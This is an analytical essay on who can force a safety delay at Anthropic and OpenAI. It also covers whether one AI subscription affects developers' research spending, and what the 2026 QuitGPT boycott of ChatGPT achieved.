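In 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch", which let investors limit the risk named in the title. The ice-cream maker's independent board fought its owner, Unilever, over the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter see a similar danger for investors at Anthropic and OpenAI, where self-appointed guardians can decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

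By November 2026 the rule had changed, and NPR reports that dissolving the trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder can refuse, so the new rule protects the trust much better against outside investors, though it does less to protect it against the founders themselves.

Tallarita worries that the founders and employees could neutralise the trust's control. He told NPR that they could "basically ally against the trustee" in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for a couple of months. Mowshowitz also read the October filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. All seven founders would have to agree, though, and they might not if the safety concern were serious.

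### What investors bought in November

Anthropic sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in its initial offering, and existing shareholders sold the rest (Anthropic, 2026). According to Zinner, the buyers in the $26 billion private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All seven received Class N shares, so the sale gave them no new general votes.

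Google and AMD had already promised about $12.5 billion of the $26 billion. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions, and its purchase of about $10 billion of shares halved the amount remaining. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards its promise to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Anthropic therefore got the money earlier than planned and without the original conditions, which gives these suppliers slightly less leverage over the company. Zinner adds that the suppliers' remaining contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

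Investors had some warning that safety might cost them money. In its October filing, Anthropic says its risk assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. In the second amendment, quoted by NPR, the company repeats its warning about catastrophic risk and says its safeguards might be inadequate. A shareholder who received these warnings would find it hard to claim later that Anthropic had hidden the possibility of a delay.

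But Mowshowitz thinks the October filing also played down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, an expensive delay could surprise investors and make the share price fall more sharply than it would have after a franker prospectus.

### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and investors could not vote out its members. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, according to *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, a summary of Fried and Reiter's paper. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them.

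Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to the employees' revolt and heavy pressure from investors. The board had the legal power it needed, but it could not make employees stay, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Many employees also owned stakes whose value depended on the company's survival.

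This was an imperfect test of whether company structure can protect a safety decision, because the board's complaint was about honesty. An independent review later found that trust between the two sides had broken down. The directors had also told employees very little about their reasons. A board that could point to a failed safety test might have kept the support of more employees.

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, owns 26% of it and holds veto rights. That stake makes the Foundation harder to ignore than a trust with no money in the company. But it also gives the Foundation a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have. A higher share price means more money for the Foundation's charitable work, so it has a financial reason to want rapid growth.

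Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's tension with its investors unresolved. Self-appointed bodies also control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but those bodies exist to make money for their beneficiaries, so their interests mostly match those of other shareholders. According to Fortune (2026), only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever installed guardians who can override investors for the sake of a mission.

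### A two-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has a model ready that would bring in $2 billion a month after the cost of running it, and its safety staff want two more months of testing. The delay would cost up to $4 billion in lost profit, or more if customers switched to a competitor for good. The company would also still have to pay for its computers. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic has enough cash to cover two months of these payments, or about $12 billion.

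The effect on the share price could be much larger. If investors took the delay as a sign of deeper trouble and the price fell by 5%, a company worth $1.5 trillion would lose $75 billion in value. Each founder's 240 million shares would lose about $1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so much of that loss would fall on the causes they support.

| Who | Power to order the delay | Ways to resist it |
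| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Direct | Arguing for release, or going ahead without approval |
| Majority of the board | Direct, by overruling the chief executive | Refusing to back the safety staff |
| Trust | Indirect, through the directors it elects | Replacing directors who support the delay, within the limits on the seventh seat |
| Founders together | Indirect, through the directors they elect | Threatening to dissolve the trust |
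| Employees | None | Threatening to leave, or siding with the founders against the trust |
| Public shareholders | None | Selling, complaining or suing |
| Suppliers that provide funding | None | Withholding money if Anthropic misses agreed targets |

If Amodei wants the delay, it will probably happen. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. Shareholders who objected could not elect a new board without the founders' votes, and a lawsuit would have to overcome the company's duty under public benefit law to consider the public.

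The outcome is much less certain if Amodei wants to release the model and the trustees want to wait:

1. The trustees ask for the test results and urge the directors to order a delay.
2. The three directors whom the trust elects alone vote for the delay, and the three elected with the founders' votes oppose it. The seventh director decides.
3. If the seventh director opposes the delay, the model goes out. The trust could replace its own three directors, but that would not change the result.
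4. If the seventh director supports the delay, the board can order Amodei to wait and dismiss him if he refuses.
5. The founders could then try to dissolve the trust, while employees threatened to leave, as they did at OpenAI.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. Under a similar rule, the vote in step 2 would go Amodei's way if the seventh seat were empty.

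The trustees have more power in one situation, when Anthropic justifies a release mainly by arguing that it adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report, so the trustees could hold up the release by refusing. But this requirement is part of Anthropic's own policy, which the company has rewritten before, most notably when it dropped its promise to pause.

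Anthropic's structure thus protects a cautious founder from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from an impatient founder.

### What a real test would look like

Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, adding that the share sale strengthened the company's resolve. The roughly $117 billion raised does make a delay easier to afford, since it would cover Anthropic's compute commitments for about 20 months at the current rate. But Kreps worries that turning so many employees into multimillionaires will "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes."

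The training delay that Amodei announced later that month is some evidence that he meant what he said. We learn little about the trust from it, because he chose the delay himself. In a real test of the trust, the model would be ready and profitable, a rival would be about to release its own, and the chief executive would want to go ahead. The directors or trustees would have to insist on waiting, and the delay would have to last until the model passed the disputed tests. Outside evaluators would also need to confirm the reason for the delay, because a company could describe one caused by a chip shortage as a safety measure.

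Companies can adopt some checks before a crisis. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts and staff pay. He also wants companies to put in writing who can pause a release, who can override the pause and what happens to executives who ignore it. Gadinis expects listed companies to disclose more about such matters because investors will keep asking.

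Outsiders could still misread a lack of public disagreement between trustees and executives. The trustees may have persuaded executives in private, or they may never have objected to anything.

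## How much difference one user's payment makes

ChatGPT's more than 50 million subscribers have no vote at OpenAI, but any of them can stop paying. With so many subscribers, one cancellation may seem to change nothing. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. It holds that even if an industry does great harm, a single consumer has no reason to avoid its products, because a single purchase doesn't affect what the industry does. Much of the debate is about factory-farmed chicken, but the arguments on both sides also apply to AI.

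### One chicken in twenty-five

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference*, imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't care whether 7 or 13 chickens have sold. When the 25th sells, the butcher orders another crate, and the farm raises another 25 birds. Customers can't see how many have sold, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order:

expected effect = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

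When supply changes in batches, the size of the batch does not alter the expected effect of one purchase, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely each is. If every n-th purchase triggers a change of n units, most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in n chance of changing n units, so the expected effect is one unit.

Kagan then corrects a detail. If exactly 150 chickens sell in a day, any one of the 150 customers could have prevented the order of a sixth crate by staying home. If 67 sell, no single customer could have changed the order, because the butcher would have ordered two crates anyway. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of buying on a day when each purchase affects whether another crate of 25 is ordered, so the average effect of a purchase is still one chicken.

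Peter Singer had used the same reasoning in 1980. If one new vegetarian in 10,000 triggers a production cut that saves 100,000 birds, each can expect to save ten.

An AI company's thresholds can be much further apart. Suppose Anthropic would drop one contract the size of its $1.25-billion-a-month deal with SpaceX for every $1.25 billion of monthly revenue it lost. Losing that much would take 62.5 million cancellations of $20-a-month subscriptions. One cancellation would have a 1 in 62.5 million chance of causing Anthropic to drop a contract, so it would reduce the company's expected spending on compute by $20 a month.

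### When the chance is smaller than 1 in n

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the chance is 1 in n. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the unsold shirts in a stove. Richard would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000.

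A customer who knows all this can be almost certain that one more sale won't cause more printing. Suppose sales average 15,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary) of 500. The chance that one purchase causes more printing is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the purchase's expected effect is about one sixteen-millionth of a T-shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's business than Kagan's butcher. Shops and wholesalers sell leftover meat for dog food, so there is slack at every stage. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and pay little attention to small changes in price. He argues that electricity works similarly, because when someone turns off the lights at home, the effect is too small for the power station to detect.

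In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018) accept that the slack exists but argue that a shopper can't tell from it how far away the next threshold is, and so can't know that a purchase is harmless. A shop that always throws away ten chickens can still order more or fewer as its sales rise and fall. On the ranchers, they argue that when prices fall, most farmers absorb the loss, but those who were barely surviving give up. An industry can therefore respond to demand even though nearly every producer in it ignores small changes.

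*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) gives the most detailed reply. It starts from an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, an average of 0.76 for each chicken bought. If one purchase had almost no expected effect, others would need to have more than the average, and shoppers rarely have reason to think that theirs is one of the purchases with little effect.

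Isaacs and colleagues also consider the idea that the signal from a purchase gets lost on its way to the farm. Imagine that shops send their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrives. This would cut the expected effect of one purchase by 90%, but also that of a million purchases. Since large changes in demand do reach the farms, small ones can't be getting lost at anything like the rate Budolfson suggests.

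Their last argument allows for large gaps between thresholds. A shopper might expect Americans to eat about 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. That is a lot of uncertainty, and it means the next threshold could be almost anywhere. On these assumptions, Isaacs and colleagues calculate that one purchase adds at least

0.76 − (0.04 × 2) = 0.68 chickens

The 0.04 is roughly the chance that the total falls within a band one million chickens wide around the most likely figure. The 2 comes from assuming that a million extra purchases would add at most two million chickens. This argument doesn't apply to Richard's customers, but only because they know his sales so precisely.

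Another awkward consequence of Budolfson's objection is that if the slack absorbs one person's abstention, it may absorb a thousand people's as well. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that the group would then have no more reason to abstain than the individual, so the supposed conflict between what one person should do and what everyone should do would disappear.

Budolfson is right that the chance of one payment making a difference depends on the facts of each market. But AI subscribers know far less about their market than Richard's customers do about his. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, and Anthropic itself misjudged how much compute it would need. Nobody outside these companies can be confident that demand is well inside a range where one payment changes nothing.

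### Helping without making a difference

Some philosophers think the argument about chances is a mistake. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects the assumption that an act can help bring about an outcome only if it might make a difference to that outcome. She agrees with the many voters in large elections who believe their vote helps their candidate win, even though they don't expect it to decide the result.

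She doesn't say that every contribution helps. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her account as two conditions, both of which must hold when the person acts:

1. The outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome might happen, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker gives the example of passengers bailing out a sinking ship. Unknown to them, the ship has pumps that never fail and will start just in time to save it. If the passengers bail fast enough, their buckets cause the ship to stay afloat, but no bucket helps, because the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway. Without the pumps, each bucket would help, even if the ship would have stayed afloat with one fewer.

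Cancelling an AI subscription to slow down development can help if enough lost revenue would slow the developer. If investors would replace every lost dollar, the cancellation is pointless on both Nefsky's account and Kagan's.

Nefsky also argues that the resulting duty is imperfect, meaning that people must do their share over time but need not act at every opportunity. She agrees that driving on one sunny Sunday isn't wrong, but thinks people should still choose not to drive often enough to do their share. An AI user could follow the same principle by keeping a subscription for important work and not using it for trivial things.

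Nefsky criticises expected-value arguments because they sometimes give people a reason so weak that a little convenience outweighs it, and because they may not cover every case. Asker objects that Nefsky's own helping account has the same two weaknesses. *What is the point of helping?* also argues that the account gives the wrong answer in some cases and that we may therefore never have the kind of reason Nefsky describes. The account is also hard to apply to spending. It can show that cancelling a subscription would help, but not how much, which a subscriber who would lose several hours of work a week needs to know.

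### What other buyers do

Economists can estimate how much difference one customer's payment makes, at least for ordinary goods. When one customer stops buying, the price falls slightly and other people buy a little more, so output falls by less than the customer gave up.

The size of these reactions depends on elasticity. The University of Hawaii's *Price Elasticity of Demand and Price Elasticity of Supply* defines the elasticity of supply as the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. If a 10% higher price leads producers to make 5% more, the elasticity of supply is 0.5. The elasticity of demand is the same ratio for the quantity that buyers want. It is normally negative, because people buy less when prices rise, so the formula uses its absolute value, without the minus sign:

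fall in output per unit withdrawn = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 0.5 and a demand elasticity of 1, this gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. To see why, take a market that sells 100 units, and suppose some customers stop buying three of them:

1. Sellers have three units too many, so the price starts to fall.
2. When the price has fallen by 2%, producers make 1% less, so output is 99.
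3. The remaining customers, who were buying 97 units, now buy 2% more, which is also about 99.
4. The market is in balance again. Output has fallen by one unit, and other customers have taken the other two.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation* proves the formula by treating the supply and demand curves as straight lines over a small change. The result becomes exact as the change shrinks towards zero. The 0.76 for chicken is an estimate of the same ratio.

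If the demand elasticity stays at 1, the answer depends on how easily producers can adjust:

| Supply elasticity | Fall in output per unit withdrawn |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |

### Why AI fits the formula badly

In the short run, AI companies are near the top row of that table, because they can't quickly build another data centre and several have more demand than they can serve. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists usage limits among the ways a company can cope with a shortage of compute. If one subscriber leaves, the company can relax the limits for someone else and use its chips just as much.

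A cancellation could even improve Anthropic's finances. The company rented expensive compute at short notice in the third quarter, and a customer whose requests ran on it might have cost more to serve than they paid.

Supply is more flexible over several years, because chipmakers can add factories and developers can order fewer data centres. A lasting fall in demand therefore reduces output more than a temporary one. Unlike the price of chicken, the price of a $20 chatbot subscription usually stays the same when demand changes, and the company instead changes how much use the customer gets for it.

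The larger problem is that the formula measures output, which is not what many critics care about. Output matters to a buyer who worries about chickens, but a person who fears a future AI catastrophe is mainly concerned with how much the payment adds to research on later models, not how many questions today's chatbots answer. Research can even grow while output falls, since a developer that loses some customers but keeps its investors could use the spare chips for experiments.

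For these critics, then, the useful thing to trace is the money.

### Do developers need the subscriber's money?

People who worry about AI risk have argued on internet forums since the early days of paid chatbots about how much one subscription matters. Some say it doesn't change a developer's research budget, because developers can raise any money they need. If OpenAI wanted another billion dollars, it would sell shares to get it. In their view, the $240 a year from one subscriber might raise the share price by a tiny amount, so that OpenAI could sell slightly fewer shares. The gain would go to the existing shareholders, who would keep a slightly larger part of the company.

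Their opponents reply that investors provide the money because customers pay. If everyone used the free version of ChatGPT, investors would doubt that OpenAI could ever earn back its costs. On this view, a subscription provides both $240 in revenue and one fifty-millionth of the evidence that people will pay for ChatGPT.

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to higher revenue by ordering far more compute. A few people have suggested that revenue might instead slow a developer down, since a company with a profitable product has less reason to take risks on the next one. That was a reasonable guess a few years ago.

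The two main positions differ on whether how much money a developer raises depends on its share price. If the developer always raises exactly what its plans require, a higher share price only helps existing shareholders. If a higher share price leads the developer to make bigger plans, customers' payments increase research.

Anthropic's accounts give some support to the first view. Even before its share sales in November 2026, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. With that much cash, no research manager would cancel an experiment because one customer left.

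But investors provided much of this money after Anthropic's sales had grown enormously, and the company needs that growth to continue to pay for the compute it has ordered. The weak demand for OpenAI's shares in the spring also suggests that funding is not unlimited.

Some funding also comes with real thresholds, such as the revenue targets that Google can set for Anthropic. Suppose $10 billion depends on a target, and as far as a subscriber knows, revenue is equally likely to land anywhere in a $10 billion range that includes the target. The subscriber's $240 has about a 1 in 42 million chance of deciding whether Anthropic gets the $10 billion, so it brings in another $240 of funding on average. If Anthropic is certain to beat the target easily, the chance is practically zero, as it was for Richard's T-shirts.

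The first side therefore seems right about any single month at a company with plenty of cash, and the second side seems right about the next several years. Neither the full $240 nor zero is a good estimate of what one subscription adds to research.

### What $20 a month might buy

Serving the subscriber uses up part of the $240. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated the company's gross margin at about 44%, which would leave roughly $106. The margin on a personal subscription may be quite different, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Someone who rarely opens the app costs very little to serve, while a heavy user on a flat fee may cost the company more than $20 a month.

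The table gives three estimates of how much research compute a year's subscription adds:

| Estimate | Assumptions | Extra research compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Another customer takes the subscriber's place, or investors supply the same money anyway | $0 |
| Middle | Other customers or investors would replace half of the $106, and 70% of the rest goes to research compute | $37 |
| High | All of the $106 goes to research compute, and so does extra money from investors | $528 |

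The high estimate assumes that investors value the company at 22 times its annual revenue, roughly Anthropic's ratio at its stock-market offering. An extra $240 of revenue then raises its value by $5,280. If the company sells 8% of itself, it receives an extra $422, which brings the total to $528 when added to the $106. This estimate is generous because the company raises that money once, not every year. Investors may also ignore such a small change or have already expected the revenue.

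How much faster does the research go? Anthropic's operating expenses are running at about $70 billion a year. If 42% of that goes to research compute, as in 2025, the research budget is about $30 billion. In the equation from Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic, 1% more research compute makes software progress about 0.45% faster. On these figures, a year's subscription moves the developer's research forward by:

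- nothing on the low estimate
- about 0.018 seconds on the middle estimate
- about a quarter of a second on the high estimate

If 50 million subscribers each had the middle effect, together they would move it forward by about ten days. The range could easily be wider, since the equation is only an assumption and a user who cancels may pay a competitor instead.

Suppose a subscription brings advanced AI forward by 0.018 seconds, which would affect 8 billion people. If there is a 10% chance that the AI will kill everyone, the expected loss is about five months of human life in total. If there is instead a 90% chance that it will prevent 30 million deaths a year, and each person saved lives another 30 years, the expected gain is also about five months. Both figures exaggerate the effect, because a rival might reach the same point first. The answer depends more on whether a person thinks AI will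 turn out well than on exactly where the $240 goes, and somebody who expects great benefits from AI can count the payment as a small good deed.

Some people who worry about AI's risks keep their subscription and donate to offset it. In *Jacob Watts's Quick takes*, Watts says he would prefer to buy access to an open model from a safety research organisation, so that any profit went to that organisation. A commenter told him not to worry about paying $20 a month, and said that donating $10 a year to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on such risks, would more than make up for it. The commenter treats the subscription as a $20 windfall for the company, and assumes that a given percentage increase in spending on safety cancels the same percentage increase in spending on AI's capabilities.

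For example, if developers spend $24 billion on capabilities and the world spends $1 billion on safety, then $240 is the same fraction of capabilities spending as $10 is of safety spending. The argument is weak because it assumes that equal percentages cancel, which nobody has shown. The commenter also suggested a box that subscribers could tick to send all of their payment to safety research. This would help only if it raised the company's total safety budget, since the company could spend the subscriber's money on safety and move other safety money elsewhere.

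Cancelling doesn't end a person's connection with AI companies either, since the shops and airlines they use may buy AI. McMullen and Halteman examined a similar worry, that part of a phone bill pays workers who buy chicken, and estimated that a $100 bill leads to about 1.6 cents of extra spending on meat and eggs. AI's share of an air fare could be larger or smaller, but buying from a company that uses AI is clearly different from paying an AI developer directly.

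### What free users contribute

Developers have good reasons for offering free versions of their chatbots, even though free users cost them money for inference. A critic of AI therefore doesn't necessarily hurt a developer by using the free version as much as possible.

Free users supply advertising, usage figures and ratings, and some of them later subscribe. Some critics on the forums suspect that a free user's data is worth more to OpenAI than a subscription.

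In a made-up example, a free user costs a company $6 a year in inference and brings in $4 from advertising, so the company loses $2. But investors value the company at an extra $100 for each active user, so when it sells an 8% stake, that user adds $8 to the money it raises. The user has added $6 to what the company can spend that year. If advertising brought in only $1 and investors cared only about sales, the same user would cost the company $5.

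The effect of free use also depends on whether compute is scarce. When demand is low, a free request may run on chips the company is paying for anyway, but at busy times it may slow down paying customers unless the company limits free use first. Free users who want to contribute less can stop rating answers and, where the service allows it, opt out of having their conversations used for training, though they would still add to the company's user count.

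Free use probably adds less to research than paying does, but it isn't a reliable way to make a company lose money. A developer that found its free users too expensive could lower their limits or show them more advertisements.

### One person and ten thousand seats

Employers can spend far more on AI than individual users. A company that pays $20 a month for each of 10,000 employees spends $2.4 million a year. On the middle estimate, that adds $370,000 to the developer's spending on research compute and moves its research forward by about three minutes. The manager who signs the contract has 10,000 times the effect of one subscriber, and probably wouldn't feel most of the inconvenience of cancelling it.

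Large customers can also get a response that an individual can't. If a $2.4 million account is about to leave, a developer's sales staff will notice, ask why, and perhaps offer a discount or a change to the product. In April 2026, Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers spending at an annual rate of over $1 million, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. If ten of them left, the company would lose at least $10 million a year, as much as if nearly 42,000 people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions.

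An employee who dislikes AI can affect part of this spending. If the employer pays a fixed price per seat, not using the chatbot saves the developer some computing costs, but the bill stays the same until the employer notices and drops the seat. If the employer pays by use, each request the employee avoids lowers the bill immediately. The Morningstar analyst expects Anthropic to replace all subscriptions with charges based on use, which would give ordinary users more control over how much they contribute, even when someone else is paying.

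## What happened when users left ChatGPT in 2026

OpenAI can easily overlook one cancelled subscription. In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT tried to organise enough cancellations to force the company to respond.

### How QuitGPT grew

QuitGPT began as a political protest. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists formed it after public records revealed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. The couple also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a fund that lobbies for looser AI regulation, according to Financial News' *ChatGPT boycott spreads in the U.S* (2026). The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, screened job applicants' résumés with a tool that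 runs on GPT-4.

In February QuitGPT's organisers said they would continue the boycott until OpenAI's leaders pledged to stop funding Trump, the Republican Party and the big technology companies' political funds. But on its website QuitGPT also talked of pushing OpenAI "over the edge" as a warning to other companies. These aims don't fit together well, because a company has a reason to give in only if it expects that doing so will end the boycott, and organisers who hope to ruin the company can't credibly promise that.

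An Instagram post by the actor Mark Ruffalo, viewed more than 40 million times, helped the campaign spread. The campaign grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks with it broke down. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reports that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting mass surveillance and "killer robots" for profit, and planned a protest at the company's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March.

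The organisers' demands also grew. In an interview for *Raving Against the Machine*, they said they would end the boycott only after OpenAI's executives committed to stopping the donations and the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, and they also wanted proof.

QuitGPT was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing. *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) describes it by then as a youth-led movement with broader worries about OpenAI's power and ambitions.

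### What the organisers counted

The campaign's totals rose quickly, but they did not all measure the same thing:

| When | Organisers' count | What it included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 17,000 | Website pledges from people who had cancelled or said they would |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | People who had joined on the website or declared their support on social media |
| Start of March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, website sign-ups and shared boycott messages |
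| Later in March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT and shared messages |
| June | 4 million | People who had "taken action" |

Only the 17,000 pledges were specifically about cancelling, and some of the people who signed had yet to cancel. By March, some people were repeating the largest figure, 2.5 million, as the number of users who had stopped using ChatGPT. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced it to a banner on the campaign's website, where the campaign claimed only that these people had "taken action". The organisers had estimated the number from signatures, social media shares and data on app use. It could therefore include people who shared a post and kept paying OpenAI, and it might count someone twice if they both signed the pledge and shared a post.

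### What the app data show

Better evidence comes from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. Its analyst Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose 775% that Saturday. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days.

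Other figures changed less. American downloads of ChatGPT rose by 14% on the Friday and fell by 13% on the Saturday, which left them about 1% below Thursday's level. They fell another 5% on the Sunday. The number of Americans using the app also fell by 13% on the Saturday, but Lee puts it just 2% below the previous week, so much of the one-day drop was probably due to lower weekend use.

Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, and on 28 February it reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. Some of the new users paid, since subscription revenue through Claude's app rose 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday.

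However, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in 60 ChatGPT mobile users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have doubled, while ChatGPT's would have shrunk by less than 2%. Anthropic could therefore have had its app's best week ever without OpenAI losing many customers.

Uninstalls are also a poor measure of lost revenue. Most people who delete ChatGPT never paid for it, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. Lee gives percentages without the number of people, so the 295% figure can't be converted into dollars.

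### What the boycott could have cost

In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto used a deliberately high guess to estimate the cost to OpenAI of users leaving. If 10 million people left and one in twenty of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers and about $10 million a month.

The guess may be high for users but low for subscribers, because a campaign about cancelling subscriptions should attract people who have one. The table sets his scenario between two extremes, at $20 a month for each subscriber and with his figure of $30 billion for OpenAI's 2026 revenue target:

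| Assumption | Subscribers lost | Revenue lost in a year | Share of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone who made the 17,000 pledges cancels | 17,000 | $4 million | 0.01% |
| Alberto's scenario | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.4% |
| All 2.5 million "actions" are cancellations | 2.5 million | $600 million | 2% |

The last row is certainly too high, since many of those actions were shared posts. OpenAI would have struggled to see the loss in its accounts because its run-rate revenue roughly doubled between late 2025 and August 2026. Revenue might still have grown slightly faster without the boycott, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

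ChatGPT's falling market share is also weak evidence that the boycott worked. Its share of American mobile use dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to the research firm Apptopia. Over the same period, Alberto reports, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Elon Musk's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. ChatGPT was losing about two percentage points a month before most people had heard of QuitGPT, so any estimate of the campaign's effect on later losses has to subtract that trend.

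### What OpenAI changed in its contract

OpenAI quickly renegotiated its terms with the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Sam Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to rework the agreement. By Monday 2 March the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not yet formally signed it.

The new wording bars the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also covers personal data that the government buys, such as location records and browsing histories. The first version mentioned only "private information", which would have left a large gap. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

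These improvements are real but limited. The ban applies to surveillance that is "intentional" and has to be read alongside existing law, so much depends on how government lawyers interpret both. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the surveillance wording a significant improvement but pointed out that it did not address autonomous weapons. The amendment also did not address political donations, the campaign's original complaint.

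QuitGPT deserves some credit for Altman's admission to employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was plainly reacting to public anger, including users' anger. He could see the one-star reviews and Claude's place in the App Store within hours.

But OpenAI's own staff were angry too. Nolan reports that many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and that one researcher said publicly he did not think the deal was worth it. Employees had already shown in 2023 that they could reverse a decision by threatening to leave. Outside critics questioned the contract's wording, and Altman tried to answer thousands of questions on X. OpenAI also agreed the amendment before QuitGPT's protest, and long before it could have known how many subscribers would stay away.

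Neither Axios nor Nolan reports that cancellations decided the matter. The most likely explanation is that several groups complained at once about a weakness OpenAI could fix without giving up much. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute had never been about mass surveillance, which suggests that the department didn't think it was conceding much either. Ending the donations or refusing all military work would have required a bigger sacrifice from OpenAI's leaders, and the campaign had much less success on those issues.

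### When boycotts work

Research on older boycotts makes this result less surprising. Brayden King, who studies management at Northwestern University, has found that boycotts tend to work through bad publicity. He says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales. People keep buying out of habit, and the boycotters may never have been customers, as with animal-rights activists who boycott KFC.

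For King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, research assistants searched five national American newspapers for boycotts of companies between 1990 and 2005. They found 133, aimed at 189 targets. King then measured how investors reacted by comparing each company's share price with what the market would have predicted:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

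He estimated a and b from how the company's shares had moved with the market over the 239 days before the boycott. For instance, if a is 0 and b is 1, the shares normally rise or fall by the same percentage as the market. If the market rises by 1% on the announcement day and the shares fall by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. King added up the abnormal returns for the announcement day and the next day, and left out cases where other important company news came at the same time.

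On average, share prices fell by about half a percent when activists announced a boycott, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage that followed, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). For a company worth $100 billion, half a percent is $500 million, which may be far more than the boycotters would ever have spent there. But the standard deviation of the two-day returns was 3.62 percentage points, about eight times the average fall, so a manager could not assume that any particular boycott would hurt the share price.

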